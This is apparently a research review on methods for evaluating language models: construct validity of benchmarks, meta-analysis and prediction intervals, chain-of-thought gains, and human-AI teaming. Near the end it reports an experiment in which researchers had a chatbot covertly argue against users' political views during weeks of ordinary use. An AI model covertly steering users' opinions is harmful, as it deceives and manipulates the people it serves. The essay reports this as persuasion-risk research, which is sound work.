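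Adding a person's accuracy to an AI's doesn't give the accuracy of the two working as a team, since the sum could exceed 100%. It is more reasonable to expect the team to do at least as well as its better member. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that this holds in a mathematical model if the person weighs all the evidence correctly, and that the team does strictly better unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. In the data the paper analyses, AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, but the workers gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

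*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the forecast question by question. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to measure the accuracy of people alone, of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B alone, and of people who chatted with one of the models. A model's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Sampling error cannot explain such a low figure, because the correlation would have been about 0.9 if the two accuracies had been the same.

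A formula that combined the scores of people alone and models alone did somewhat better. Its forecasts correlated at 0.63 with the results of people who went straight to the model, and at 0.55 with the results of people who first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 or 5 points when people used them, depending on whether those people had tried the question first. Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap partly to people's ability to catch mistakes, since Llama made more of them.

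However, people sometimes make good use of a model's abilities. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 points on average when they worked with AI, and they gained even from a model that scored below the typical person. Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but which did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

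The medical trial tested one kind of task, on three models that have since been replaced, so it does not establish that people generally do badly with language models. Its more lasting result is that a model could score 94.9% on its own without measurably benefiting the people who used it.

### When separate study works

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a reason to expect that scientists can often study the parts of a system separately. Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions between their parts are weak compared with those within each part. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures within a room soon even out, while heat passes slowly between rooms. An engineer studying one room can ignore the others over a short period, but over a longer one needs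 to know roughly how warm each of them is overall.

If language models are like this, researchers need to test far fewer than 1,024 settings. Suppose the ten features fall into five pairs, and interactions occur only within pairs. A researcher can then predict the results for all 1,024 settings by testing the baseline and three settings for each pair, 16 in total, provided they know which features are paired.

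The best evidence that separate effects add up comes from training small models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five published improvements to a model's design or training, each with two random seeds, and measured how well the models predicted text. The benefits mostly added up, and the model with all five improvements did best. Interactions were small compared with the largest benefits, and their pattern was similar for both seeds.

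Small interactions can still affect whether a modest improvement is worth adopting. Replacing some of the model's attention layers with a design that needs less computation reduced its prediction error by about 0.049 on the study's scale with an ordinary training method, but by only about 0.024 with a newer method, Muon. Another change, an extra gate on the attention layers, would have looked worth adopting if tested alone, because it reduced the error by 0.019 when Sengupta added only the gate to the baseline, but it gave no benefit on average across the 16 combinations.

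Sengupta tested only half of the combinations, and so could not separate the interaction between two improvements from the joint effect of the other three. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 50 million active parameters, and the study measured prediction error, not how the models responded to particular prompts.

Research on the inner workings of models gives some hints about where interactions occur. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) altered pairs of pathways in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. In all 18 comparisons, interactions were larger when both pathways fed into the same point, as Simon's picture predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measured how much a name's appearance in two places affects whether a model repeats it. The two appearances together always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the interaction shrank from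 −1.25 in a model with 160 million parameters to −0.34 in one with a billion. Four small models are too few to establish that larger models are more additive in general.

To show that findings about behaviour are nearly decomposable, researchers would have to choose combinations of changes at random, publish forecasts that add up the separate effects, and then run the tests. Random choice matters because researchers may otherwise pick combinations where they already expect trouble, or ones that make their own method look compatible with others. If the findings are nearly decomposable, the forecast errors should be only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same setting, and they should not grow quickly as more changes are combined.

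Researchers should also be able to predict which changes will interact strongly, and the same groups of changes should interact in other models. None of the studies of prompts and model changes described here meets this standard. In GPT-4.1, effects came close to adding up on average, but the test covered only one family of prompts, with a single run each. MEMIT and RMU combined well even in the same layers, so two changes can affect the same part of a model without interacting much. Knowing which layers each method alters would therefore not have been enough to identify the safe combinations.

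## Whether two studies measure the same thing

Anyone who combines the effects from several studies assumes that the studies measured the same thing. Suppose one study finds that the checking instruction improves "reasoning" by eight points, and another finds no improvement. If both tests measure the same ability, the results conflict or the effect depends on some other feature of the setting. But if one test uses logic puzzles and the other uses questions about everyday physics, the results may not conflict, and the average of eight and zero describes neither ability. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and study one ability under two names, so that nobody compares the results.

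### What the labels on benchmarks hide

Studies of "hallucination" can measure different rates. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "hallucination", "value alignment" and "human-likeness" among the terms with competing definitions, which papers often leave vague. Narrower terms have the same problem. Coreference is when words refer to the same person or thing, such as "Marta" and "she". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found that three datasets labelled for coreference are based on subtly different ideas of what counts as coreference, and that systems rank differently depending on the evaluation.

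Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models should rank in a similar order on both. They also grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models barely differed on them or because of formatting problems.

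Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative, so a model that looks less biased than others on one benchmark may look more biased on another. Among benchmarks of abilities, rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so the two labels may not mark different abilities.

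Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. Model rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark also agreed more than model rankings for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

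BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may mostly measure reasoning ability. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

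These correlations do not establish what each benchmark measures. "Bias" may cover several separate tendencies, so two good tests of different tendencies could give different results. Tests of two different abilities can also produce the same ranking if stronger models do better at both. Boglioni and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting predicted scores. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such correction, and general improvement probably has a large effect in their sample, which includes models from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters.

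### What benchmark papers define and defend

A construct is an ability or trait that researchers infer from test results because they cannot observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports a claim about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well benchmark papers establish it. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, of which 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these down to 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then recorded what each paper claimed to measure, the task and scoring rule it used, and how it defended the claim.

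| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the papers with a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers would contest, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. The 35.2% is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to combine results. About 80 of the papers set out to measure reasoning, and without such comparisons a reader has little basis for deciding which of their results can be combined.

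The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the construct, exclude other skills from the test, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any data they reuse, check whether the questions appear in training data, use statistics, analyse the models' errors and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. An exam that forbids calculators illustrates the limits of reused data. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from the exam cannot predict how a model handles larger numbers.

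They also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of school arithmetic, but are less sure what it shows about "logical reasoning". A GSM8K result can therefore be combined more safely with other arithmetic results than with results on logic puzzles.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes a test valid. Suppose a model solves 85% of a set of logic puzzles, and its developer says it reasons well. The three most influential accounts of validity each require different evidence for this claim.

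*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations among constructs and test results. In such a network, reasoning might be the ability that people use for puzzles and number sequences and that usually accompanies a good working memory. A high puzzle score is evidence of good reasoning if the relations between puzzle scores and other scores match those expected in the network.

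Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention to what people infer from a score. The evidence might justify using a model's 85% score on a set of puzzles to choose it for similar puzzles, but not for tax returns. For Messick, validity also included the ethical consequences of using a score.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter standard. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The puzzles would measure reasoning only if the model had an ability to reason and more of that ability led to more correct answers. Lin applies this standard to a model that agrees with the statement "I worry about the future". Even if the model gives such answers consistently, they do not measure anxiety unless the model has anxiety.

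### Freiesleben's argument for networks

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben defends the oldest of these accounts for language models. The argument in Freiesleben (2026), *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, can be set out in five premises:

1. Researchers describe language models in terms of human abilities such as reasoning, and readers understand these words as they would for a person.
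2. A benchmark score supports such a description only if an account of construct validity connects the two.
3. The causal account requires evidence that the ability exists inside the model, which nobody has for complex abilities.
4. The inferential account of Messick and Kane offers little help in working out what the ability is.
5. The network account gives the ability a meaning without requiring proof that it exists inside the model.

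Hence the network account is the best of the three for current research on what models can do.

A defender of the causal account could attack the third premise with evidence from inside the models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but Freiesleben doubts that this amounts to finding a mechanism for reasoning. The defender could instead conclude that nobody should attribute abilities to models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what a model will do. The defender could also equate the ability with the behaviour, but this would leave little of the causal account, because success on one kind of task does not cause success on another.

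The fourth premise is less controversial, since Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. His concession also makes the conclusion more modest. If the accounts complement one another, as Freiesleben allows, the argument shows only which should come first, not which is correct.

Borsboom objects mainly to the fifth premise, arguing that very few psychological terms can be identified unambiguously by their place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may be too simple because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model. More benchmarks help only if they produce different patterns of scores. If nearly all scores rise together as models get larger, a hundred more benchmarks may not separate reasoning from knowledge any better than ten.

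The network account also makes it harder to combine studies. If a construct's meaning depends on its network, two groups with different networks mean different things by "reasoning", even when they use the same puzzles. They can pool the puzzle scores, but they would need to agree on a network before pooling conclusions about reasoning.

### Testing reasoning in four steps

Freiesleben turns the network account into a procedure. Most researchers who study reasoning start by writing a benchmark, and may leave out important parts of reasoning because suitable questions were hard to find. Freiesleben recommends defining the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human cognitive abilities with three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level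 contains broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory. The top level is a general factor that explains why people who do well in one area tend to do well in others.

The next step is to build a test for each narrow task. One item in a sequence test might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the next number should be 21. The items should represent the whole task and should not have appeared in the models' training data. If another group has built its own sequence test, the scores on both should correlate strongly. Anyone who wants to use the score to choose a model for tax forms has to check that it predicts success with tax forms.

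Researchers then combine the task scores into a score for reasoning. If $T_{km}$ is the score of model $m$ on task $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the network gives to the task, the reasoning score is

$$R_m = \sum_k w_k T_{km}$$

Researchers calculate this score for many models and compare the correlations with those the network predicts. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

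The last step is to resolve any conflict between the predictions and the data. Freiesleben mentions studies in which language models did very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which does not fit the human theory.

### When the network and the data disagree

A correlation can be lower than expected simply because the scores contain a lot of random error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such error. If two abilities have a true correlation of $r$, and the tests for them have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of

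$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

Suppose reasoning and working memory have a true correlation of 0.8 in language models, but each test has a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation would be $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the two abilities are barely related.

Lin therefore argues that researchers should have evidence of reliability before making strong claims about psychological traits, and evidence of construct validity before making strong claims about what causes those traits to change. Established human tests commonly have reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9, but Lin finds that many measurements of language models fall well below this under realistic conditions. High reliability, like agreement between repeated runs, does not show that a test measures the right thing.

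If random error cannot explain the conflict, other explanations remain. The memory test may not measure memory in models, because a model can look back at the digits in its prompt while a person has to keep them in mind. The reasoning test may contain puzzles that the models saw in training. Or the tests may be fine, and the two abilities may be less closely related in language models than in people. We cannot tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A theory predicts test scores only when combined with assumptions about the tests, so when a prediction fails, either the theory or the assumptions may be wrong.

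Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for designing them are still immature. This is reasonable, but researchers who keep revising their tests until the correlations come out as expected will never discover that the network is wrong. They can reduce this risk by revising a test only for independent reasons, such as proof that its questions were in the training data, and by settling on the new version before they recalculate the correlation.

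The prediction about emotional intelligence is particularly doubtful for language models. If larger models do better on both kinds of test, the scores will correlate even if the tests are perfect and the abilities are otherwise unrelated. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) reports that abilities extracted statistically from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Researchers would have to control for model size before treating such a correlation as evidence against the network or the tests.

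### Whether to start from human psychology

Freiesleben's network comes from research on people, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists design a personality test for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and check how each question relates to the trait in that population. These relations may differ in a language model, and the trait itself may not make sense for one.

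A language model can appear to have a typical human personality even if it gives the same answer to every question. Personality questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the questions for each trait are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything averages 3 on every trait. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's scores would look typical.

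Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test for measurement invariance before they compare people with models. Let $X$ be the answer to a question, $\xi$ the true level of the trait and $g$ the group. The test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every answer, level and group, where $F$ is the distribution of answers. In other words, people and models with the same level of extraversion should give the same answers equally often. Nobody can observe $\xi$ directly, so researchers usually check whether each question is as closely related to the others in one group as in the other.

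Comparisons between models can fail this requirement too. The general knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could therefore raise a model's average score considerably, but it would be absurd to say it had increased the model's general intelligence.

The evidence on personality mostly supports these doubts. Lin reports that the structure of human personality fits language models' answers poorly, and that some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Models' answers may also fail to predict their behaviour. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone electric shocks, models told to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no assigned personality.

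Freiesleben nevertheless gives two reasons to start from human theory. Human theory is more mature and better supported than any theory of abilities in language models, and starting from it keeps the technical meaning of words such as "reasoning" close to what readers expect. He accepts that the network for language models may eventually look different.

Human psychology is less mature than it can appear. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, observes that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. This objection applies less strongly to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has unusually strong support, than to borrowing human measures in general.

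The second reason is stronger, and Sühr and colleagues largely agree with it. They write that if researchers claim to have measured a trait with a clear human counterpart, such as intelligence, the results have to make sense within the human network. They prefer to define new traits that describe how language models actually differ, and to give them new names. Both sides can therefore agree that a benchmark of "reasoning" has to meet human expectations of reasoning. But this creates a difficulty for Freiesleben's last step, because each time researchers revise the human network to fit data from language models, "reasoning" moves further from what readers understand by the word, and at some point it would be more honest to use a new name.

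Lin takes a position between the two and recommends computational analogues, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that models work as people do. Some measures of this kind have done better than questionnaires. One study judged models' values from text they wrote freely and largely recovered the structure that psychologists had found in human values. Another measured whether models associated neutral words with positive or negative feelings, with scores that correlated above 0.85 with the tone of the text the models produced. The poor results from questionnaires may therefore be partly due to the questionnaires themselves.

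### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

Exams work for people because a few good answers are evidence that someone understands much more than the questions cover. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand things. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and a question about the definition will reveal it.

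They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

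The guarantee holds only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If language models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people do not, they may pass the exam without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples and edit existing ones. In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

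The models failed on 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and they misclassified about 28% of the examples. The published "potemkin rate" for classification is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1. Adding correct classifications to the keystone improved its predictions only modestly.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that the link a nomological network would include between defining a concept and using it was weaker in language models than they assume it is in people. But they did not give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, which is convincing for rhymes but less so for game theory, where many students can recite a definition and still fail to construct an example. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the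 rates are probably out of date. The findings are still a reason to check whether success on one test predicts success on another in language models, even where teachers can safely assume it does in people.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested in two ways whether models agreed with themselves, and the results illustrate how hard it is to say what a test measures. In the first test, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example of that concept. In the second, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote and answered new questions related to it, then graded its answers. Claude 3.5 was among the least consistent of nine models on the first test and the most consistent on the second, while Gemini 2.0 did well on the first and worst of all on the second. The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.3. Nine models are too few to show that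 the tests conflict, but the results give no reason to think they measure the same thing.

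## Pooling studies and predicting new results

Meta-analysis statistically pools the results of separate studies, accounting for the size and precision of each result. If twenty groups test the same instruction, counting how many found that it helped would ignore these differences, treating a study with 50 questions like one with 50,000 and a gain of one point like a gain of thirty. Meta-analysis is useful only if the studies measured the same thing.

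### One true effect or many

In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, every study estimates the same true effect, and the results differ only through sampling error. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect differ between studies:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of study $i$, $\mu$ is the average true effect, $u_i$ is the difference between the true effect in study $i$ and that average, and $e_i$ is sampling error. The standard deviation of $u_i$, written $\tau$, measures heterogeneity, the variation in true effects between studies.

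Suppose five studies of the checking instruction find effects of 12, 8, 3, −2 and −6 points, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 3, but the results vary too much to share one true effect. If the true effect were 3 in every study, nearly all the results should lie between 1 and 5, and only one does. Assuming a shared effect would give the average a standard error of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ and a 95% interval of 3 ± 0.9, which would make the results look like good evidence for a small, reliable gain.

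The variance of the five results is 53. Sampling error accounts for 1 of this, which leaves $\tau^2 = 52$, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. The standard error of the average is then $\sqrt{53/5} \approx 3.3$, and even its sign is uncertain. An interval for the true effect in a sixth study has to include both the uncertainty about the average ($53/5 = 10.6$) and the variation between studies:

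$$3 \pm 3.18\sqrt{52 + 10.6} \approx 3 \pm 25$$

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because five studies give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. The resulting 95% prediction interval runs from about −22 to 28.

Even with 500 studies that varied in the same way, the prediction interval would still run from about −11 to 17, although we would know the average to within 0.6 points. Someone who wants to use the instruction in a new product needs the prediction interval, but many papers report only the confidence interval for the average.

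Papers often also report $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain. It is 98% in the example. If every effect and every standard error were a tenth as large, $I^2$ would still be 98%, although the instruction would then hardly matter anywhere. A high $I^2$ therefore indicates that true effects differ, while $\tau$ measures how much they differ.

Researchers can try to explain the differences using meta-regression, which relates the results to features of the studies. Perhaps the studies that found 12, 8 and 3 used arithmetic problems and the other two used common-sense questions. But the first three may also share a developer, a prompt format or a scoring rule that the other two lack, and researchers cannot tell from five results which of these features matters.

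### Where step-by-step prompting helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled results on step-by-step prompting (also called chain-of-thought, or CoT). They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared this method with direct answers, which together made 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, scores averaged 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1 without it.

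A single average over all 110 papers would have hidden this pattern. It would also have depended on which tasks researchers chose to study, most often mathematics.

Papers on mathematics may differ from papers on common sense in other ways, such as the models they use. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense and reading. On the general knowledge test MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output.

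These results may partly explain why Vaugrante and colleagues found no average gain from "Let's think step by step", since only some of their questions involved arithmetic. They don't explain why the prompt also didn't help on the arithmetic questions. A more likely explanation there is that the models tend to reason step by step without being prompted.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much it matters when models write out their reasoning despite being asked to answer directly. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they checked. They compared two ways to get a direct answer. One was to ask for the final answer only. The other was to write the opening of the answer for the model and stop it after 16 word fragments, which left no room for reasoning.

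When 29 open models received only the request, 43% of their GSM8K answers ran past 16 fragments, and most of these long answers contained reasoning. With its reasoning mode switched off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max still gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition problems. Step-by-step prompting raised its score 2.7 points above its answers to the request alone and 16.0 points above its forced answers. If long answers score about as well as step-by-step ones, step-by-step prompting can improve only the short 21%, and the gain over answers to the request alone should be about $16.0 \times 0.21 \approx 3.4$ points, close to the measured 2.7.

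Two groups could therefore report gains of 2.7 and 16.0 points for the same model on the same questions, and both would be right. A meta-analysis would record the difference as heterogeneity, and nobody could explain it unless the papers described how the direct answers were obtained. The choice also reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five.

The pattern across tasks seems more reliable than the size of the gains. Sprague and colleagues checked in their own tests that direct answers came early in the output, and Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. Studies of training show a similar pattern. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that models trained on general material with written-out reasoning outperformed those trained on plain answers by the widest margin on mathematical and open-ended tasks. *Are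 Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models trained to reason did not consistently beat others on everyday logic, where they often followed formal rules to conclusions that people would reject.

The question is also going out of date. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) casts doubt on whether telling models to reason step by step still helps those that do so anyway, and users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. The pooled gains from 2024 still fairly describe the instruction's effect on models of that time.

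### An average accuracy of 80%

One meta-analysis shows how poorly an average can predict the next case. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) pooled tests of programs that classify Twitter posts by sentiment, for example as positive or negative. Most of these programs were much simpler than today's chatbots, and the data ended in 2022.

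The 20 studies reported between 2 and 39 trials each, 195 in total. Trials from one study usually share data and methods, so Rohde and colleagues split the variation into one more part than the basic model does:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \xi_j + \zeta_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\xi_j$ is study $j$'s deviation from the overall average, $\zeta_{ij}$ is trial $i$'s deviation from its study's average, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is sampling error. Average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 85%. Differences between studies accounted for about 71% of the variation, differences within studies for about 29%, and sampling error for almost none.

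The average is fairly precise, but the published variances imply a prediction interval of just under 50% to about 98% for a new trial in a new study. Anyone who built such a program and expected 80% could have seen a result well below or well above that.

Rohde and colleagues also recorded twelve features of the studies, including the language of the posts, the learning method and the amount of training data. Together, these features explained only a third of the variance between studies. Part of the trouble is that all 20 studies reported accuracy, and the same accuracy could mean good or poor performance depending on the data. If 90% of the posts in a dataset are positive, a program that calls every post positive is 90% accurate, and guessing gives a higher score with two categories than with three.

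### Persuasion in surveys and in ordinary use

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models persuade people better than humans do. Seven studies with 17,422 participants met their criteria and provided twelve effects. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no clear difference. An estimated 76% of the variation among the effects was due to real differences between them rather than sampling error ($I^2$ = 76%).

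The paper describes the interval as the expected range of true effects, but it is the range for the average of those effects. If the twelve effects were about equally precise, the published figures imply a prediction interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so a new study could easily find either people or models well ahead.

To explain the variation, Hölbling and colleagues looked at the model family, the topic, and whether participants held a conversation or read a single message. None of these made a significant difference when tested alone. A regression with all three explained 82% of the variance between studies, but it had six coefficients for only seven studies, and each study had a different combination of the three factors. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a regression with so many coefficients for so few studies can fit almost any results.

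Some of the coefficients are also hard to believe. They imply that, when topic and format are equal, GPT-4 models are less persuasive than GPT-3 models but more persuasive than Claude models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later compared seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the Claude models were the most persuasive. Newer Claude models may be more persuasive than those in the meta-analysis. But an experiment that gives every model the same task can compare models directly, while the meta-analysis had to separate the effect of the model from the other differences between studies.

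Chen and colleagues also found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The literature search for the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, so its average of 0.02 covers only models up to Claude 3.7 and cannot be used to judge how today's models compare with people.

All seven studies in the meta-analysis recruited participants through paid online panels and gave them a persuasive message or conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 people to use it. For one group, after four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. A second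 group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view. A control group received no persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

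The gap exists mainly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot ever mentioned basic income to only 60% of the users in the covert group. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average shift among the 60% was about $0.034/0.6 \approx 0.06$ standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, presumably because a passing remark persuades less than a whole conversation on the subject.

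Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended. In a side experiment, they paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly, it would still be about 0.2 standard deviations, or six times the covert effect.

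These results measure something different from the meta-analysis, which compared models with human persuaders, but they still reveal a weakness it shares with other meta-analyses. An estimate of heterogeneity covers only the ways in which the included studies differ from one another, so a prediction interval for "a new study" applies only to a new study of the same kind. Because all seven studies guaranteed that participants encountered the persuasive message, no calculation based on them could have shown how much that guarantee matters.

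Pooled estimates are not always heterogeneous. As with interactions, effects that differ in points may agree as proportions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled 32 estimates of how far a warning about AI persuasion protects people from it. The amount of persuasion without a warning varied a lot between issues and studies, so the paper expressed each effect as a percentage of that amount. Warnings reduced persuasion by 48% on average, with no significant heterogeneity.

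However, all 32 estimates came from two experiments by one team, and they were imprecise. The interval for the average, from 37% to 60%, suggests that a typical estimate had a standard error of around 30 percentage points. With that much noise, a test could fail to detect considerable differences between the true effects.

### Forecasting as a stricter test

Researchers can average the results of any set of studies, however little the studies have in common. A forecast can turn out wrong, so it is a better test of whether the findings amount to knowledge. Researchers can use a model's recent scores to forecast its next scores on similar material, but this does not help with a new kind of task. Three other methods are meant to forecast results on tasks that the forecaster has not seen.

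Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions by their demands and models by what they can do. They wrote instructions for 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. A false-belief story might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model then used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

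A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

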